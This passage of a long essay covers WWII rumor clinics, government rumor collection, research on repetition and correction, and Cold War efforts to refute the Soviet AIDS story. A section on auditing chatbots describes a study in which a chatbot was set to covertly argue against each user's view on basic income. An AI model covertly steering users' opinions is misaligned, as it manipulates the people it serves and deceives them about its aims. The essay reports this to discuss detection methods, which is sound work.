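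The police or the Army could have refuted the rumor by saying whether anyone had been killed, but tracing it to its source gave her a better story. According to Gerald Karey's *The Rumor Project*, the Office of War Information worried that a flat official denial is rarely as colorful as the rumor it answers. An account of how a remark about humor became a rumor of a massacre can be colorful enough to compete. But this one took four names and several trips across Boston to produce, and by then the clinic had more rumors than it could print.

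### How far the clinics spread and why they stopped

Reader's Digest and American Mercury ran articles about the Boston clinic that urged readers to write down damaging stories from their own towns and mail them to Knapp, according to Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip*. Many of the 1,000 rumors Knapp classified probably arrived this way. If so, the collection overrepresents stories that offended the kind of person who writes to a magazine, which may partly explain its large share of wedge rumors.

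Allport and Knapp helped other cities start clinics, including Syracuse, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Montreal. Each clinic worked independently under its own rules. *Psychology for the Fighting Man*, a 1943 handbook for the Army, advised company commanders to set up clinics on the Boston model, though it described keeping soldiers busy as more effective.

Estimates of the number of clinics differ. Atlas Obscura reports at least a dozen operating at one time, Smithsonian magazine reports more than 40 newspapers and magazines in the United States and Canada over the whole war, and Behavioral Scientist reports more than 50 clinics besides Boston's in less than a year. According to Mental Floss, the New York Times reported as many as 40 newspapers on January 24, 1943. The Times figure is the best single estimate because it dates from when the clinics were running. Behavioral Scientist's higher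 number may include groups that gave speeches and handed out pamphlets but had no regular column.

Most clinics faded in 1943, though the Nevada State Journal in Reno still had a column in August 1944. Behavioral Scientist links the decline to a drop in rumors as the war went better. The New England Historical Society blames the Office of War Information, which set strict conditions for federal money, required heavy paperwork, and told The New York Times in 1943 that printing rumors spread them. Both explanations may be right. Washington was divided over the clinics, however. Smithsonian reports that J. Edgar Hoover, director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and Eleanor Roosevelt both praised them.

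### The federal collection

The Office of War Information also collected rumors, but mainly to learn what people were saying. It answered them indirectly, with facts that seldom mentioned the rumor. The Library of Congress now holds the files and describes the system in its finding aid, *The World War II Rumor Project Collection* (1995). Field representatives of several federal agencies recruited "correspondents" in their communities, including dentists, beauty shop operators, policemen and librarians, to write down what they heard. The representatives forwarded the reports to Eugene Horowitz in Washington, who sorted them by state and subject with a colleague, William Webber. The subjects included sugar rationing, war bonds, race discrimination and the Russian front, and one folder held reports that Horowitz decided were not rumors.

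The government gave its correspondents some training. They used short skits to practice memorizing snatches of conversation, and they studied diagrams of how rumors pass through a social network. The government told them to record each rumor without naming the person who told it.

Teachers ran a separate collection among high school and college students. Some had their own reasons to tidy the evidence and took out jokes and rumors to "show the best of their pupils". At one school, nobody asked students to give their race because of local tensions, but the teacher collected the papers in order, which made the students identifiable, and wrote in each student's race afterwards.

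The officials who designed the project expected the objection that the government was asking people to spy on their neighbors. A document on its methods warned organizers not to let the community feel "that a Gestapo is being organized", and an editor underlined "Gestapo" in red and noted that a government document couldn't use the word. The Library of Congress' *World War II’s “Rumor Control” Project* describes it as citizens spying on one another in the name of patriotism, and compares it with George Orwell's *1984*. A reader commented on the page that a democracy recording rumors without names has little in common with secret police, who want the names.

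The reader has a point, and the absence of names is the strongest defense of the project, but it is not a complete one. Another commenter, who had read some of the reports, noticed that correspondents described the people they overheard in phrases such as "below average intelligence". People talking in a barber's chair did not know that their remarks would be sent to Washington, and in a small town a description can identify someone almost as well as a name.

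State governments could be less careful about anonymity. According to the Oregon Secretary of State's *We Are Being Invaded With Lies and Propaganda*, Oregon's Rumor and Propaganda Division asked citizens not to repeat a rumor to anyone, even at home, to ask whoever told it where they had heard it, and to report it at once. The division promised to investigate, publish the facts and pass relevant information to the FBI. Rumor collection, which had been anonymous, could now help identify the people who told the rumors.

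Organizers also hoped that reporting a rumor would slow its spread by giving people who heard it something useful to do besides telling a friend. The Library of Congress (2021) calls this a bit overly optimistic. People conscientious enough to telephone a state office were probably not the ones spreading the rumor.

Knapp thought that the enemy had inspired only a small percentage of the rumors, although newspapers and magazines often blamed the Axis powers. An Office of War Information paper, reproduced in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*, compared rumors with enemy propaganda since Pearl Harbor and found relatively little relation between them. The historian Nick Cull told Mental Floss that the office found most of the rumors were race-based lies that Americans were telling each other.

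The finding was awkward for the clinics, because blaming the enemy is effective. Tamotsu Shibutani's entry *Rumor* describes it as the one control method that seemed to work, because people who believe the enemy has a powerful propaganda machine can dismiss any inconvenient story as its product. The federal paper warned against doing this too much, since people might decide they could not beat such a clever enemy. People who attribute every unwelcome report to enemy propaganda will also reject the true ones, so the method may lower belief in rumors without making them better at telling true reports from false ones.

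### Who believed rumors in Syracuse

Collections of rumors can't show how many people believed them. Floyd Allport, a psychologist at Syracuse University and Gordon's older brother, studied that question with Milton Lepkin in a city with a rumor clinic. They published the results in 1945 as *Wartime Rumors of Waste and Special Privilege*. According to Time's summary, *Who Believes Rumors?*, they presented twelve false rumors about rationing to a cross section of 537 residents.

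The most popular rumor was that a prominent government official had three cars and a large underground tank of gasoline for his own use. Forty-five percent of the residents, about 240 people, believed it. Thirteen percent, about 70 people, believed that producers had so much gasoline in storage that tankers were dumping it at sea. Time also reports that one citizen in four believed at least one of the twelve rumors, partly or fully. That figure and the 45 percent cannot both be right, since everyone who believed the story about the official believed at least one rumor. The lower figure may be an average across the twelve rumors, which would fit the two percentages that Time gives, but that is a guess.

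The data on who believed what are clearer than the totals. People who objected to rationing believed more of the rumors, as did opponents of the New Deal, Roosevelt's program of economic reform, and people the researchers classed as fault finders. Shibutani's summary also lists people who had suffered personally from shortages. Residents with relatives or close friends in combat overseas believed fewer. Floyd Allport concluded that frustration, a guilty conscience and love of a good story inclined people to accept rumors. Those with a guilty conscience were presumably people who were giving up little for the war and were relieved to hear that an official was giving up less.

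The Syracuse result is some of the best wartime evidence on belief-congruent falsehoods. Having a grievance predicted belief in the rumors better than having a personal stake in the war did. This is in some tension with the law of rumor, because the war surely mattered most to families with someone in combat, yet they were the more skeptical group. The result doesn't refute the law, because the law concerns how much rumor circulates rather than who believes it, and because these rumors were about gasoline.

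The survey can't show whether resentment of rationing led people to believe that officials cheat or the belief led them to resent rationing, because a single round of interviews would find the two together in either case. A good refutation of the story about the underground tank might reduce both if the belief produces some of the resentment, but it would change little if the resentment produces the belief.

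People also seem to have believed rumors more readily if they had heard them before. Men believed more of the rumors than women did, probably, according to Time, because they were generally more hostile to rationing and had heard more rumors. Again, it is uncertain which was the cause, because people who enjoy such stories hear more of them from their friends. Later research makes it more likely that repetition contributes to belief. Adam Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015) tested a real political rumor, that President Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. In his experiments, asking people to repeat the rumor to themselves increased its power. Psychologists call the tendency to find a claim more believable after encountering it before the illusory truth effect. Poynter (2017) reported a study that also found repetition, prior beliefs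 and a person's sense of security to be the strongest influences on openness to rumors, a list similar to the Syracuse one.

Self-selection would bias a survey that judged the Syracuse clinic by comparing belief in rumors among regular readers of its column with belief among other residents. An opponent of the New Deal who was angry about gasoline rationing had little reason to spend Sunday morning reading a defense of the government. A mother with a son in the Pacific probably read all the war news she could find, including the column, and she belonged to a group that believed fewer rumors anyway.

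The bias could also run the other way. Floyd Allport's lovers of a good story might well have turned to the clinic first, because it regularly printed such stories. The Herald, for example, printed one about a munitions worker whose head exploded after she had her hair permed. Clinic readers would then look more credulous than they would have without their taste for gossip.

Researchers can try to remove the bias by comparing people with similar traits. For example, among people who thought rationing unfair, they might check whether regular readers of the clinic's column believed fewer rumors than the rest. This helps with every trait the survey measured, but not with traits it missed, such as a general trust in newspapers. The Syracuse sample would also be small for this comparison. If, say, 150 of the 537 residents objected to rationing and one in five of those read the column, the comparison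 would include only 30 readers.

A better test was possible. Department stores were already putting the column in pay envelopes, so a store could have put it in a randomly chosen half of them and asked all its employees a month later what they believed. The histories of the clinics describe no such experiment.

### What Gordon Allport concluded

Gordon Allport helped design the clinics but later became less enthusiastic about them. He and Postman had no measure of the clinics' effect when they wrote *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), though they thought the columns had given the American public some "rumor immunity", so that many people would now hesitate before believing or repeating a story.

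"Rumor immunity" would mean that reading refutations of rumors, such as the story about the underground gasoline tank, also helped people judge new rumors that no newspaper had answered. To show this, Allport and Postman would have needed to give readers and non-readers of the columns a new false rumor that no clinic had printed and a new true report, and find that the readers were more doubtful of the rumor and just as willing to believe the report. They had no such test, so the public's immunity was a hope rather than something they had shown.

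By *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), Allport had come to doubt that the method affected deep prejudice, and he saw only a modest use for it in warning everyone else that wedge rumors "are not in the best interests of the nation". Warning people that a rumor is harmful is different from refuting it. Someone who learns that a story about Jewish draft dodgers hurts the war effort has a reason not to repeat it, and that reason could hold even if they half believe the story. The clinics might therefore have made some people keep quiet without making them less prejudiced.

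Shibutani reached much the same view in his later review of the subject. He thought denials were usually ineffective because a rumor doesn't develop unless people find it plausible, and he wrote that appeals for the public's help against rumors achieve little beyond making people more aware that someone may be deceiving them. The two men's agreement carries some weight, mainly because Allport was judging his own project and had good reason to be generous to it. Both knew the evidence well, but their opinions didn't rest on controlled measurements, and the size of the clinics' effect on belief remains unknown.

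### Collecting what a chatbot says in private

Collecting rumors was the part of the clinics' work that plainly succeeded. Within three weeks the Herald had more than it could print, and the federal office filled folders with rumors from nearly every state. Fact-checkers now have public tiplines, which serve the same purpose as the readers' letters. These are telephone numbers or accounts on messaging services such as WhatsApp where anyone can forward a suspicious message. Fact-checkers also use software to search public posts for fast-spreading claims, a job similar to the wardens'.

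Tiplines share a weakness with the letters. People forward stories they doubt, so they are least likely to report falsehoods that fit their beliefs. A man who resents immigrants, for example, has no reason to ask about a story that confirms his opinion. The wardens compensated for this because the bartender wrote down the story about insane soldiers whether or not the man telling it believed it. Distributing answers has also become harder. Dannagal Young, a political scientist whom Smithsonian interviewed, notes that newspapers no longer control access to information as they did in the 1940s, and only 5 percent of Americans now prefer to read their news in print.

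Neither method would pick up a claim that an AI system makes in a private conversation unless the user repeats or forwards it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a rumor comes up in one of every 1,000 conversations in a city, and each of 300 wardens overhears 50 conversations a week. Together they overhear 15,000 conversations and should hear the rumor about 15 times. If a chatbot instead makes the same claim to one in 1,000 of its users, and those users tell nobody, the wardens won't hear it, however many of them there are.

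Chat donation is the nearest substitute. Users download their conversations with a chatbot and give copies to researchers, who can read the chatbot's arguments, the person's replies and any different wordings of the same claim for different people. This also avoids much of the old objection about spying, because people hand over their own conversations. But donations can easily miss a claim that reaches few people. If a claim is made to one user in 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that none of 500 donors received it. Researchers would need about 3,000 donors for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example. Donors are also volunteers, and like the teachers who wanted to show the best of their pupils, they can first delete what embarrasses them.

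Auditors can pose as users, put planned questions to a chatbot, and record its answers, without waiting for volunteers. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot covertly oppose each user's view of basic income, the subject came up in about 3.4 percent of conversations. An auditor who only chatted about everyday matters would therefore need about 87 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. One mention would not prove covert persuasion, because an honest chatbot sometimes talks about basic income too. An auditor would learn far more by raising the subject directly, once as a supporter and once as an opponent, because the study's chatbot would have argued against both.

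That works if the auditor already thinks to test for basic income. Wardens could report a rumor on a subject nobody had thought of, as Harrison did when he heard the story about Native American soldiers at Fort Devens and told Sweeney. An audit covers only the subjects on its list and the kinds of users its designers imagine. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation with a real person may also treat a new account differently, so an audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence for long-standing users than for new ones.

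AI companies are better placed than any outsider to detect propaganda written with their models, because the conversations take place on their own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published threat reports describing accounts they closed for misuse, including some used to write propaganda. Such reports can include details that no tipline or audit would find: the instructions the operators typed, the languages and audiences they chose, and sometimes links between accounts that looked unrelated. The reports usually contain much less information about whether anyone believed the propaganda.

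The reports cover only what a company detects and decides to publish, so readers cannot tell from them how many operations went unnoticed. They also miss the small open models that operators can train to persuade and run on their own machines. And a company is an unreliable source on its own attempts to persuade. Audits and donated chats remain useful there because neither requires the company to report on itself.

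The objection to the federal project would apply more strongly to a company with greater access. A company that screens everyone's conversations for propaganda hears far more than a dentist or a librarian could, and it can link what it hears to the user's account. The Office of War Information, by contrast, told its correspondents to leave out names.

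## Whether denying a rumor spreads it

Each Sunday the Boston Herald printed a false story, which some readers had presumably never heard, and then refuted it. The Office of War Information came to think that columns like this did harm and explained why in a paper for newspaper editors and civic groups. Britain's Home Intelligence Division obtained a copy, marked it secret and circulated it in February 1943, noting that the paper agreed almost completely with British experience.

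### The case against printing rumors

The Office of War Information's *Rumours in Wartime* (1943) bases its argument on 4,500 rumors that the office had analyzed over 11 months. It lists seven dangers of a campaign against rumors. The campaign may circulate the stories it denies, and it may circulate more of them than it effectively denies. It may make a community too "rumor-conscious", create an uneasiness in which new rumors grow, and exaggerate the enemy's cleverness. It may deny only some kinds of rumor and leave the others freer to spread. Finally, one group may take over the campaign and refute only the stories that offend its own members.

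The clinics wanted one of the things on this list, since Knapp had told The Harvard Crimson that their main aim was a "rumor conscious" public.

The office worried most about hate rumors, its name for wedge rumors. They were the largest class in the collection, and their targets included Jews, Black Americans, the British, farmers, draft boards and the Red Cross blood service. Factual denials seemed to have little effect on them. When someone exposed one, another expressing the same hatred replaced it. The office concluded that the hatred mattered more than the false information in the rumors.

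It recommended two alternatives to the usual denial. Editors could publish many facts about the subject without mentioning the rumor. If people were saying that Army canteens overcharged soldiers for cigarettes, a newspaper could publish the canteens' prices. Or editors could print the rumor in a long list that made the same accusation against many targets: the British were getting rich on the war, and so were big business, labor, farmers, Catholics, Jews, Baptists and Stalin. A reader who believed the accusation against Jews might notice that the list accused all the others of the same thing.

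The list's weakness is that it includes eight hate rumors where a clinic would have printed one, and a reader with several dislikes could agree with several of them. The office did not report testing the method.

The office also did not expect either method to cure hatred. It wanted community campaigns against the causes of hate, although it gave little guidance on how to run one. It thought facts could still help with people who repeated a hate rumor thoughtlessly and felt no strong hatred. Gordon Allport reached much the same conclusion about refutation in 1954, so he and the office disagreed more about whether to print the rumor than about hatred.

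The evidence that new hate rumors replaced the old ones was weak. The collection averaged more than 13 rumors a day, and hate rumors were the most common kind, so a new one would have followed almost any that a newspaper exposed, even if everyone who believed the exposed rumor had stopped believing it. To show replacement, the office would have needed to compare towns where newspapers denied a rumor with similar towns where they didn't. Replacement is plausible, and Allport and Postman noticed the same pattern when accusations against Jews moved from draft evasion to the black market, but neither observation measures the effect of a denial.

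The office had also changed its mind about the enemy's role. A government memorandum of January 1942, quoted by Karey, described rumor as one of the Axis powers' most effective forms of propaganda and raised the suspicion that Axis-inspired rumors were already circulating in the United States. By 1943 the office had found little relation between the rumors and enemy broadcasts, although it still believed that enemy agents planted some. It warned that blaming the Axis for everything made the enemy seem unbeatable and might lead people to tune in to Axis radio because they assumed everybody else was listening. The office preferred to tell people that a rumor played into the enemy's hands, which an editor can say truthfully without knowing who started it.

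All this advice was based on the idea that rumors show what people don't know. Hall (2021), in *New Collection Online*, quotes a draft in which the organizers called rumors a guide to "information gaps which need to be filled". One person in Utah complained that the government was hiding how bad things had been at Pearl Harbor, and one in Indiana asked why nobody would tell the public about the Aleutian Islands. According to Hall, officials worried about such suspicions, so they published more about the progress of the war and explained why they had to keep some things secret.

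Less sensibly, the office asked citizens to disbelieve any sensational story that had not appeared in the newspapers or on the radio. In January 1942, that rule would have led people to reject accurate accounts of the damage at Pearl Harbor, which the government had not yet admitted.

### The clinics' reply

In October 1942 the office issued guidelines for running a clinic and sent a long questionnaire to groups that wanted to start one. According to Atlas Obscura, groups that completed it received a manual that became known as a "rumor bible". The manual required a project director, a research director, an educational director, analytical assistants, field reporters and an advisory council. Women's groups and student clubs could rarely find so many people. The manual also used examples from the Herald's column to illustrate mistakes.

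Allport criticized an office report that attacked the clinics, and cooperation between Boston and Washington broke down. The Boston experts replied that it was better to "drag a false rumor into the open" and refute it, because an exposed rumor does less damage than a hidden one. According to the New England Historical Society, Allport also published a study arguing that his approach was more effective, although he and Postman later conceded that the effect was hard to measure.

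The office wasn't entirely consistent either. Karey found that the office proposed flat denial as one technique and described it as showing faith that people would choose correctly when truth and falsehood were clear.

Both sides could have been right about different readers. The column might have corrected readers who already believed a rumor, but those who had never heard it might have remembered the story and forgotten the denial. Whether there were many readers of the second kind depends on how repetition affects belief, which psychologists did not test carefully until the 1970s.

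### What repetition does to belief

In three sessions of the first experiment on the illusory truth effect, participants rated how true plausible statements seemed. Some statements were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and others were false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). Half of the statements in the later sessions were repeats, and participants rated the repeats truer each time, whether or not they were actually true. The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily people process a statement, which increases when they have seen it before. Fluent statements are often true, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, even when it comes only from repetition.

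*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants to estimate how much repeating a statement makes people rate it as truer. The average effect was g = 0.37 (a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples) after correcting for the tendency of small studies with weak results to go unpublished, and 0.57 without the correction. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means that about 64 percent of the ratings of repeated statements would be above the average for new ones.

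Most of the studies used trivia that people had no reason to care about. With news headlines, which are much more like rumors, the effect was only 0.17. Berinsky's experiment on the "death panels" rumor shows that repetition can also strengthen belief in a claim about a divisive subject, but the result for news headlines suggests that the increase is usually small.

The office's objection to denials concerned claims that people meet together with a statement that they are false. Ye and colleagues compared several ways of marking a claim as false, and their *Supplementary Information* gives the results:

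| How people first met the statement | Effect of repetition (g) |
|---|---|
| No sign of whether it was true | 0.43 |
| A bare "false" label | 0.27 |
| A doubtful phrase, such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 |
| A source known to make false statements | −0.21 |
| Feedback right after each judgment that it was false | −0.58 |
| Feedback later that it was false | −0.90 |

A negative number means that people found the repeated statement less true than a new one. On this evidence, repeating a falsehood and explaining that it is false does more good than harm. A label alone is less dependable, since the researchers could not distinguish its effect from that of no label once they allowed for other differences between studies. The Herald's column was closer to feedback than to a label, because it gave the facts and often the reason for the rumor's appeal.

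The evidence in these rows is limited. The figure for immediate feedback comes from two results and the figure for labels from five. In some of the studies with late feedback, participants received it just before they gave their ratings, when they were most likely to remember it.

The analysis also supports the office's advice to ask anyone repeating a rumor where he got his facts. When researchers asked participants to judge whether a statement was true the first time they encountered it, the later effect of repetition fell to 0.10. A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. The benefit of judging a statement seems to wear off after about two days, but asking the question takes little effort.

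### The backfire scare

For about a decade many psychologists thought the office had been right, mainly because of a study of a flu vaccine handout. The handout, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, listed myths about the vaccine beside the facts. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) describes the results. Immediately after reading the handout, people could tell the myths from the facts and were more inclined to get vaccinated. Thirty minutes later, they mistook more myths for facts than people who had never seen it, and fewer of them intended to get the vaccine. The explanation seemed to be that readers had forgotten the label "myth" but still felt they had heard the claim somewhere.

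Other researchers could not reproduce this result, according to *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025). If it were generally true, almost every rumor clinic would have left its readers worse informed within hours. In 2020 Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested the case the office had worried about most, in which a correction introduces people to a falsehood they have never heard. Their three experiments, with 1,718 participants, produced substantial evidence against this danger, which two of the researchers had earlier publicized. A week later, people who had read the correction relied on the false claim no more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

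A second kind of backfire involved people's motives for rejecting a correction. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments in which students read an invented news report on President George W. Bush's claims about Iraq. Some versions added that official investigators had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely than those who did not to say that Iraq had possessed such weapons. A second experiment did not reproduce this result for conservatives as a whole, but a correction about tax cuts produced a similar reaction. The study became famous because it seemed to explain why political falsehoods survive fact-checking.

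Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In a study published in 2019, they tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. Nyhan and Reifler also joined them to test corrections of false statements Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. Trump's supporters accepted the corrections to a considerable extent, but their opinion of him hardly changed.

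The Trump result is the closest modern parallel to what the office said about hate rumors. A correction can change someone's belief about a fact without changing the loyalty or hostility behind it. The failure to find backfire therefore answers only part of the office's argument. It shows that denying a rumor rarely strengthens belief in it, even among people who would like it to be true. But the experiments usually measure only belief in the corrected claim, so they don't show that these people will reject the next rumor about the same group.

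Researchers could test this by refuting a wedge rumor for half of the participants, then telling everyone a different false story about the group the rumor targeted. If the refutation lowered belief only in the first story, that would support the office's claim that denial does not reduce the supply of hate rumors.

A denial is also safest when people read it. Survey participants read the correction because researchers put it in front of them, but a Herald reader could look at the italics and turn the page, and a person scrolling past a headline today can do the same.

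### How much a correction achieves and how long it lasts

In 2021 Porter and Wood reported experiments with fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks lowered belief in falsehoods by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the falsehood raised belief by less than 0.07 points. One correction therefore changed belief at least eight times as much as one exposure, although people may see a popular rumor many times and its refutation once or never.

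People can accept a correction and still reason from the falsehood, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Researchers usually study it with a story about a warehouse fire. An early report says that gas cylinders and oil paints were in a closet, and a later one says that the closet was empty. Researchers then ask indirect questions, such as what caused the black smoke, and count the answers that mention gas or paint. According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, a retraction at most halves that number, even among people who remember and accept it. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (2024) also states that corrected participants typically don't return to the level of a group that never encountered the falsehood.

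One reason is that the retraction leaves the fire without an explanation. The fire still happened, the smoke was still black, and gas and paint would explain it. When researchers said instead that investigators had found arson materials, the influence of the gas and paint disappeared. A more emphatic denial without a new explanation didn't help, and in one set of experiments, telling people that paint and gas "were never on the premises" made them rely on the false account even more.

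The evidence on how long corrections last is mixed. Most of the effects Porter and Wood found were still detectable more than two weeks later. But a 2022 study by John Carey and colleagues in the United States, Britain and Canada found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about COVID-19 at first, but the gains did not persist, even when people saw fact-checks repeatedly. The studies may disagree partly because they covered different subjects and because people were still hearing a great deal of false information about the virus between surveys.

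*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) reports that corrected beliefs last better when people remember the details of the correction, including that the claim was false. It describes an earlier study in which the gains held up better over short intervals and in younger people. According to *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024), when people forget those details, the familiar falsehood comes to mind easily as an answer. So even if reading a denial doesn't usually backfire, its benefit can shrink as people forget why the claim was wrong.

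One large corrective campaign had discouraging results. Listerine's maker had advertised the mouthwash as a cold remedy for more than 50 years when the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to correct the claim. The company spent $10 million over 16 months on 30-second television ads, each with a five-second disclosure in the middle. Belief that Listerine could relieve colds fell significantly but stayed high, and 57 percent of users still named its supposed medical benefits as a key reason for buying it. This was a hard test of correction, because the company was correcting its own successful advertising in the middle of more advertising. But it also seems closer to the conditions in which people encounter rumors than a laboratory experiment is.

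### When to answer and what to write

The office's rule against printing any hate rumor is too strict, but its concern about reach still makes sense. Let p be the share of an audience that has already heard a rumor, b the drop in belief when those people read the denial, and c the rise in belief among people who first meet the rumor there. The average improvement is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Suppose a denial produces a gain of 10 points (b) among people who have heard the rumor and a loss of 2 points (c) among people who haven't. If half the audience has heard the rumor, the average gain is 5 − 1 = 4 points. If one person in ten has heard it, the average is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points, a net loss. The denial breaks even when about 17 percent of the audience has heard the rumor.

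The 2020 experiments suggest that c is close to zero when people read the whole correction, in which case answering rarely does harm. But c might be larger for people who see only a headline. Silence still makes sense for a little-known rumor that shows no sign of spreading, partly because editors have limited space and attention. Once a rumor is spreading, people who haven't heard it probably will, and without a correction they will hear it from someone who believes it.

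Research favors the clinics' approach to wording over the office's, because an answer works better when it clearly identifies the falsehood. In an experiment by Ecker and colleagues, refutations that fully reminded people of the false information reduced its influence more than refutations with a partial reminder or none, apparently because the reminder helped people connect the refutation to the false information. A writer can name the rumor once, say plainly that it is false, and spend most of the answer on what is true.

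The answer should also offer an explanation to replace the one it refutes. The Herald did this in a modest way when it refuted the canteen story, reporting that the Army did not overcharge soldiers and that it ran the canteens to sell them goods at reduced prices. Frances Sweeney's inquiry into the Fort Devens rumor did it better, because it also explained why people were telling the story. Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend that kind of explanation if it is simple and plausible.

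Repeating the answer to a rumor helps when people have heard the rumor repeatedly, but after a single exposure to a falsehood, three retractions worked no better than one. Repetition can also look suspicious. Mock jurors convicted more often when the judge gave a long legal explanation for disregarding a piece of evidence than when the judge simply ruled it out.

### Blanketing when claims are unlimited

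The office's preferred method, publishing facts without naming the rumor, has two problems even without AI. Readers have to notice for themselves that the facts contradict what they heard. And in the warehouse experiments, mentioning another possible explanation did not reduce reliance on the false one unless the new explanation became part of the same account. A newspaper that publishes canteen prices may inform people who never heard the rumor but leave believers thinking that their own camp is different.

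The case for blanketing is strong when officials are withholding information. If people invent casualty figures because the government has published none, publishing the real figures answers all the invented ones at once. This matters more when AI can generate false figures faster than anyone can deny them.

In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements as many as 27 times and asked a week later how true they seemed. Belief kept rising with repetition, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The results fit a logarithmic curve, on which the first showing adds as much belief as the next two combined, or the four after that, and 27 showings raise belief less than five times as much as one. A propagandist with unlimited computing power therefore still has to roughly double the number of exposures for each equal gain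 in belief, and so does a government that repeats the truth.

The curve starts again with every new claim. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation, as the unrestricted AI did in the experiments with debaters, benefits from the steep first part of the curve 37 times. It can also reword an old claim. In the meta-analysis, repetitions that kept the meaning but changed the words raised belief at least as much as exact repetitions, though few studies had tested them. Rewording may also help hide the repetition. In one experiment that Hassan and Barber describe, a newspaper interview repeated a sentence about microcredit up to seven times, and readers who recognized an attempt to persuade them became less inclined to believe the claim.

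Governments and newspapers can use AI too, and it drafts factual articles as easily as false ones. But in 1943 the office worked with newspapers and radio networks that reached most households, while a rumormonger had only conversation. Now both sides compete for the same few minutes of a reader's attention, and thousands more accurate articles may only give people more to scroll past. The defender also has to stay truthful, so it eventually runs out of useful facts about a subject, while a rumormonger can keep inventing claims.

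The office's neglected second method may suit these conditions better than its first. Nobody can answer thousands of invented stories in which one group after another profits from a war, but an editor could put many of them side by side to show readers the pattern. Software can already sort claims by meaning, so finding the common accusation would be much easier than it was for clerks in Washington. Readers would then need to recognize one accusation instead of checking every story. It is as uncertain now as it was in 1943 whether this works on people who dislike the accused group.

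## Official rumor pages and the credibility of the messenger

The Office of War Information tried to answer rumors without repeating them, but later agencies have mostly put the false claim and the facts side by side. They check the claim with specialists and publish a short answer, with evidence, under their own names. The agency's name can matter as much as the evidence, because the people most inclined to believe a rumor about the government often trust the government least.

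### The AIDS story

In 1981 the US State Department set up the Active Measures Working Group, a part-time committee that exposed Soviet disinformation. ("Active measures" was the Soviet term for covert influence, such as forged documents and planted news stories.) Its members came from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad. According to *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012), there is strong evidence that CIA officials wanted the State Department in charge because readers would find its reports more credible than the CIA's.

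The group called its method Report-Analyze-Publicize. American offices overseas sent in the forgeries and false stories they came across, and analysts worked out where these came from, with help from defectors who had run such operations. The group then published cases it could prove with unclassified evidence. Its first report, in October 1981, was four pages long, and the State Department sent out 14,000 copies. The members chose cases they could win, so their record doesn't show how they would have done with less clear-cut claims.

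Their best-known case began in 1983, when the Patriot, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, reported that the American military had created the AIDS virus. The Soviet weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta repeated the story in October 1985. In 1987 alone the story ran more than 40 times in the Soviet-controlled press, and media in over 80 countries repeated it in 30 languages. Kathleen Bailey, who chaired the group, replied in the Los Angeles Times with *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987), where she wrote that none of the story was true and blamed a Soviet campaign for it.

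The group's 1987 report on Soviet disinformation got little attention until October, when Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev brought a marked-up copy to a meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz and complained that it nourished hatred of his country. Three days later the Soviet Union promised to disavow the AIDS story. This is unusually good evidence for rumor control, because the people spreading a falsehood reacted to a particular report and then retreated. But American officials were also refusing to cooperate on AIDS research while the campaign continued, and Gorbachev wanted better relations for the sake of arms control. Schoen and Lamb concede that he might have made the same decision without the group. They also suggest that the group helped bankrupt the Soviet Union by driving up its spending on disinformation, but this claim is much weaker because they don't show that the group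 caused the increase.

Schoen and Lamb acknowledge that nobody systematically surveyed foreign opinion before and after the group's reports, so it is unclear whether the reports changed the public's mind. They rely on examples, such as an Austrian publication that checked an anonymous document with the American embassy and then exposed it as a forgery. In a telephone survey of 500 African Americans, which the Population Reference Bureau summarized in 2005, 27 percent believed that a government laboratory had produced AIDS, and 48 percent thought HIV was man-made. The story clearly outlived the Soviet campaign, but the survey can't show that the refutation failed, because belief might have been higher in 1987.

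The rumor had also started without the Soviets. The historian Douglas Selvage, interviewed in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, explains that some gay Americans were already accusing the federal government of making the virus in 1983, and that some African Americans came to believe similar stories. African Americans had reasons to be suspicious. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service had watched the effects of syphilis on Black men in Alabama without treating them properly, even after penicillin became available. When the Soviets retreated, the rumor lost a powerful distributor, but the reasons for suspicion remained, and people who already distrusted the government were hearing the denial from that same government.

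The working group lost most of its experienced members after 1987 and published its last report in 1992. The State Department's later unit for countering foreign disinformation, the Global Engagement Center, closed in December 2024, and the department shut the smaller office that replaced it the following April.

### Rumor pages and who still runs them

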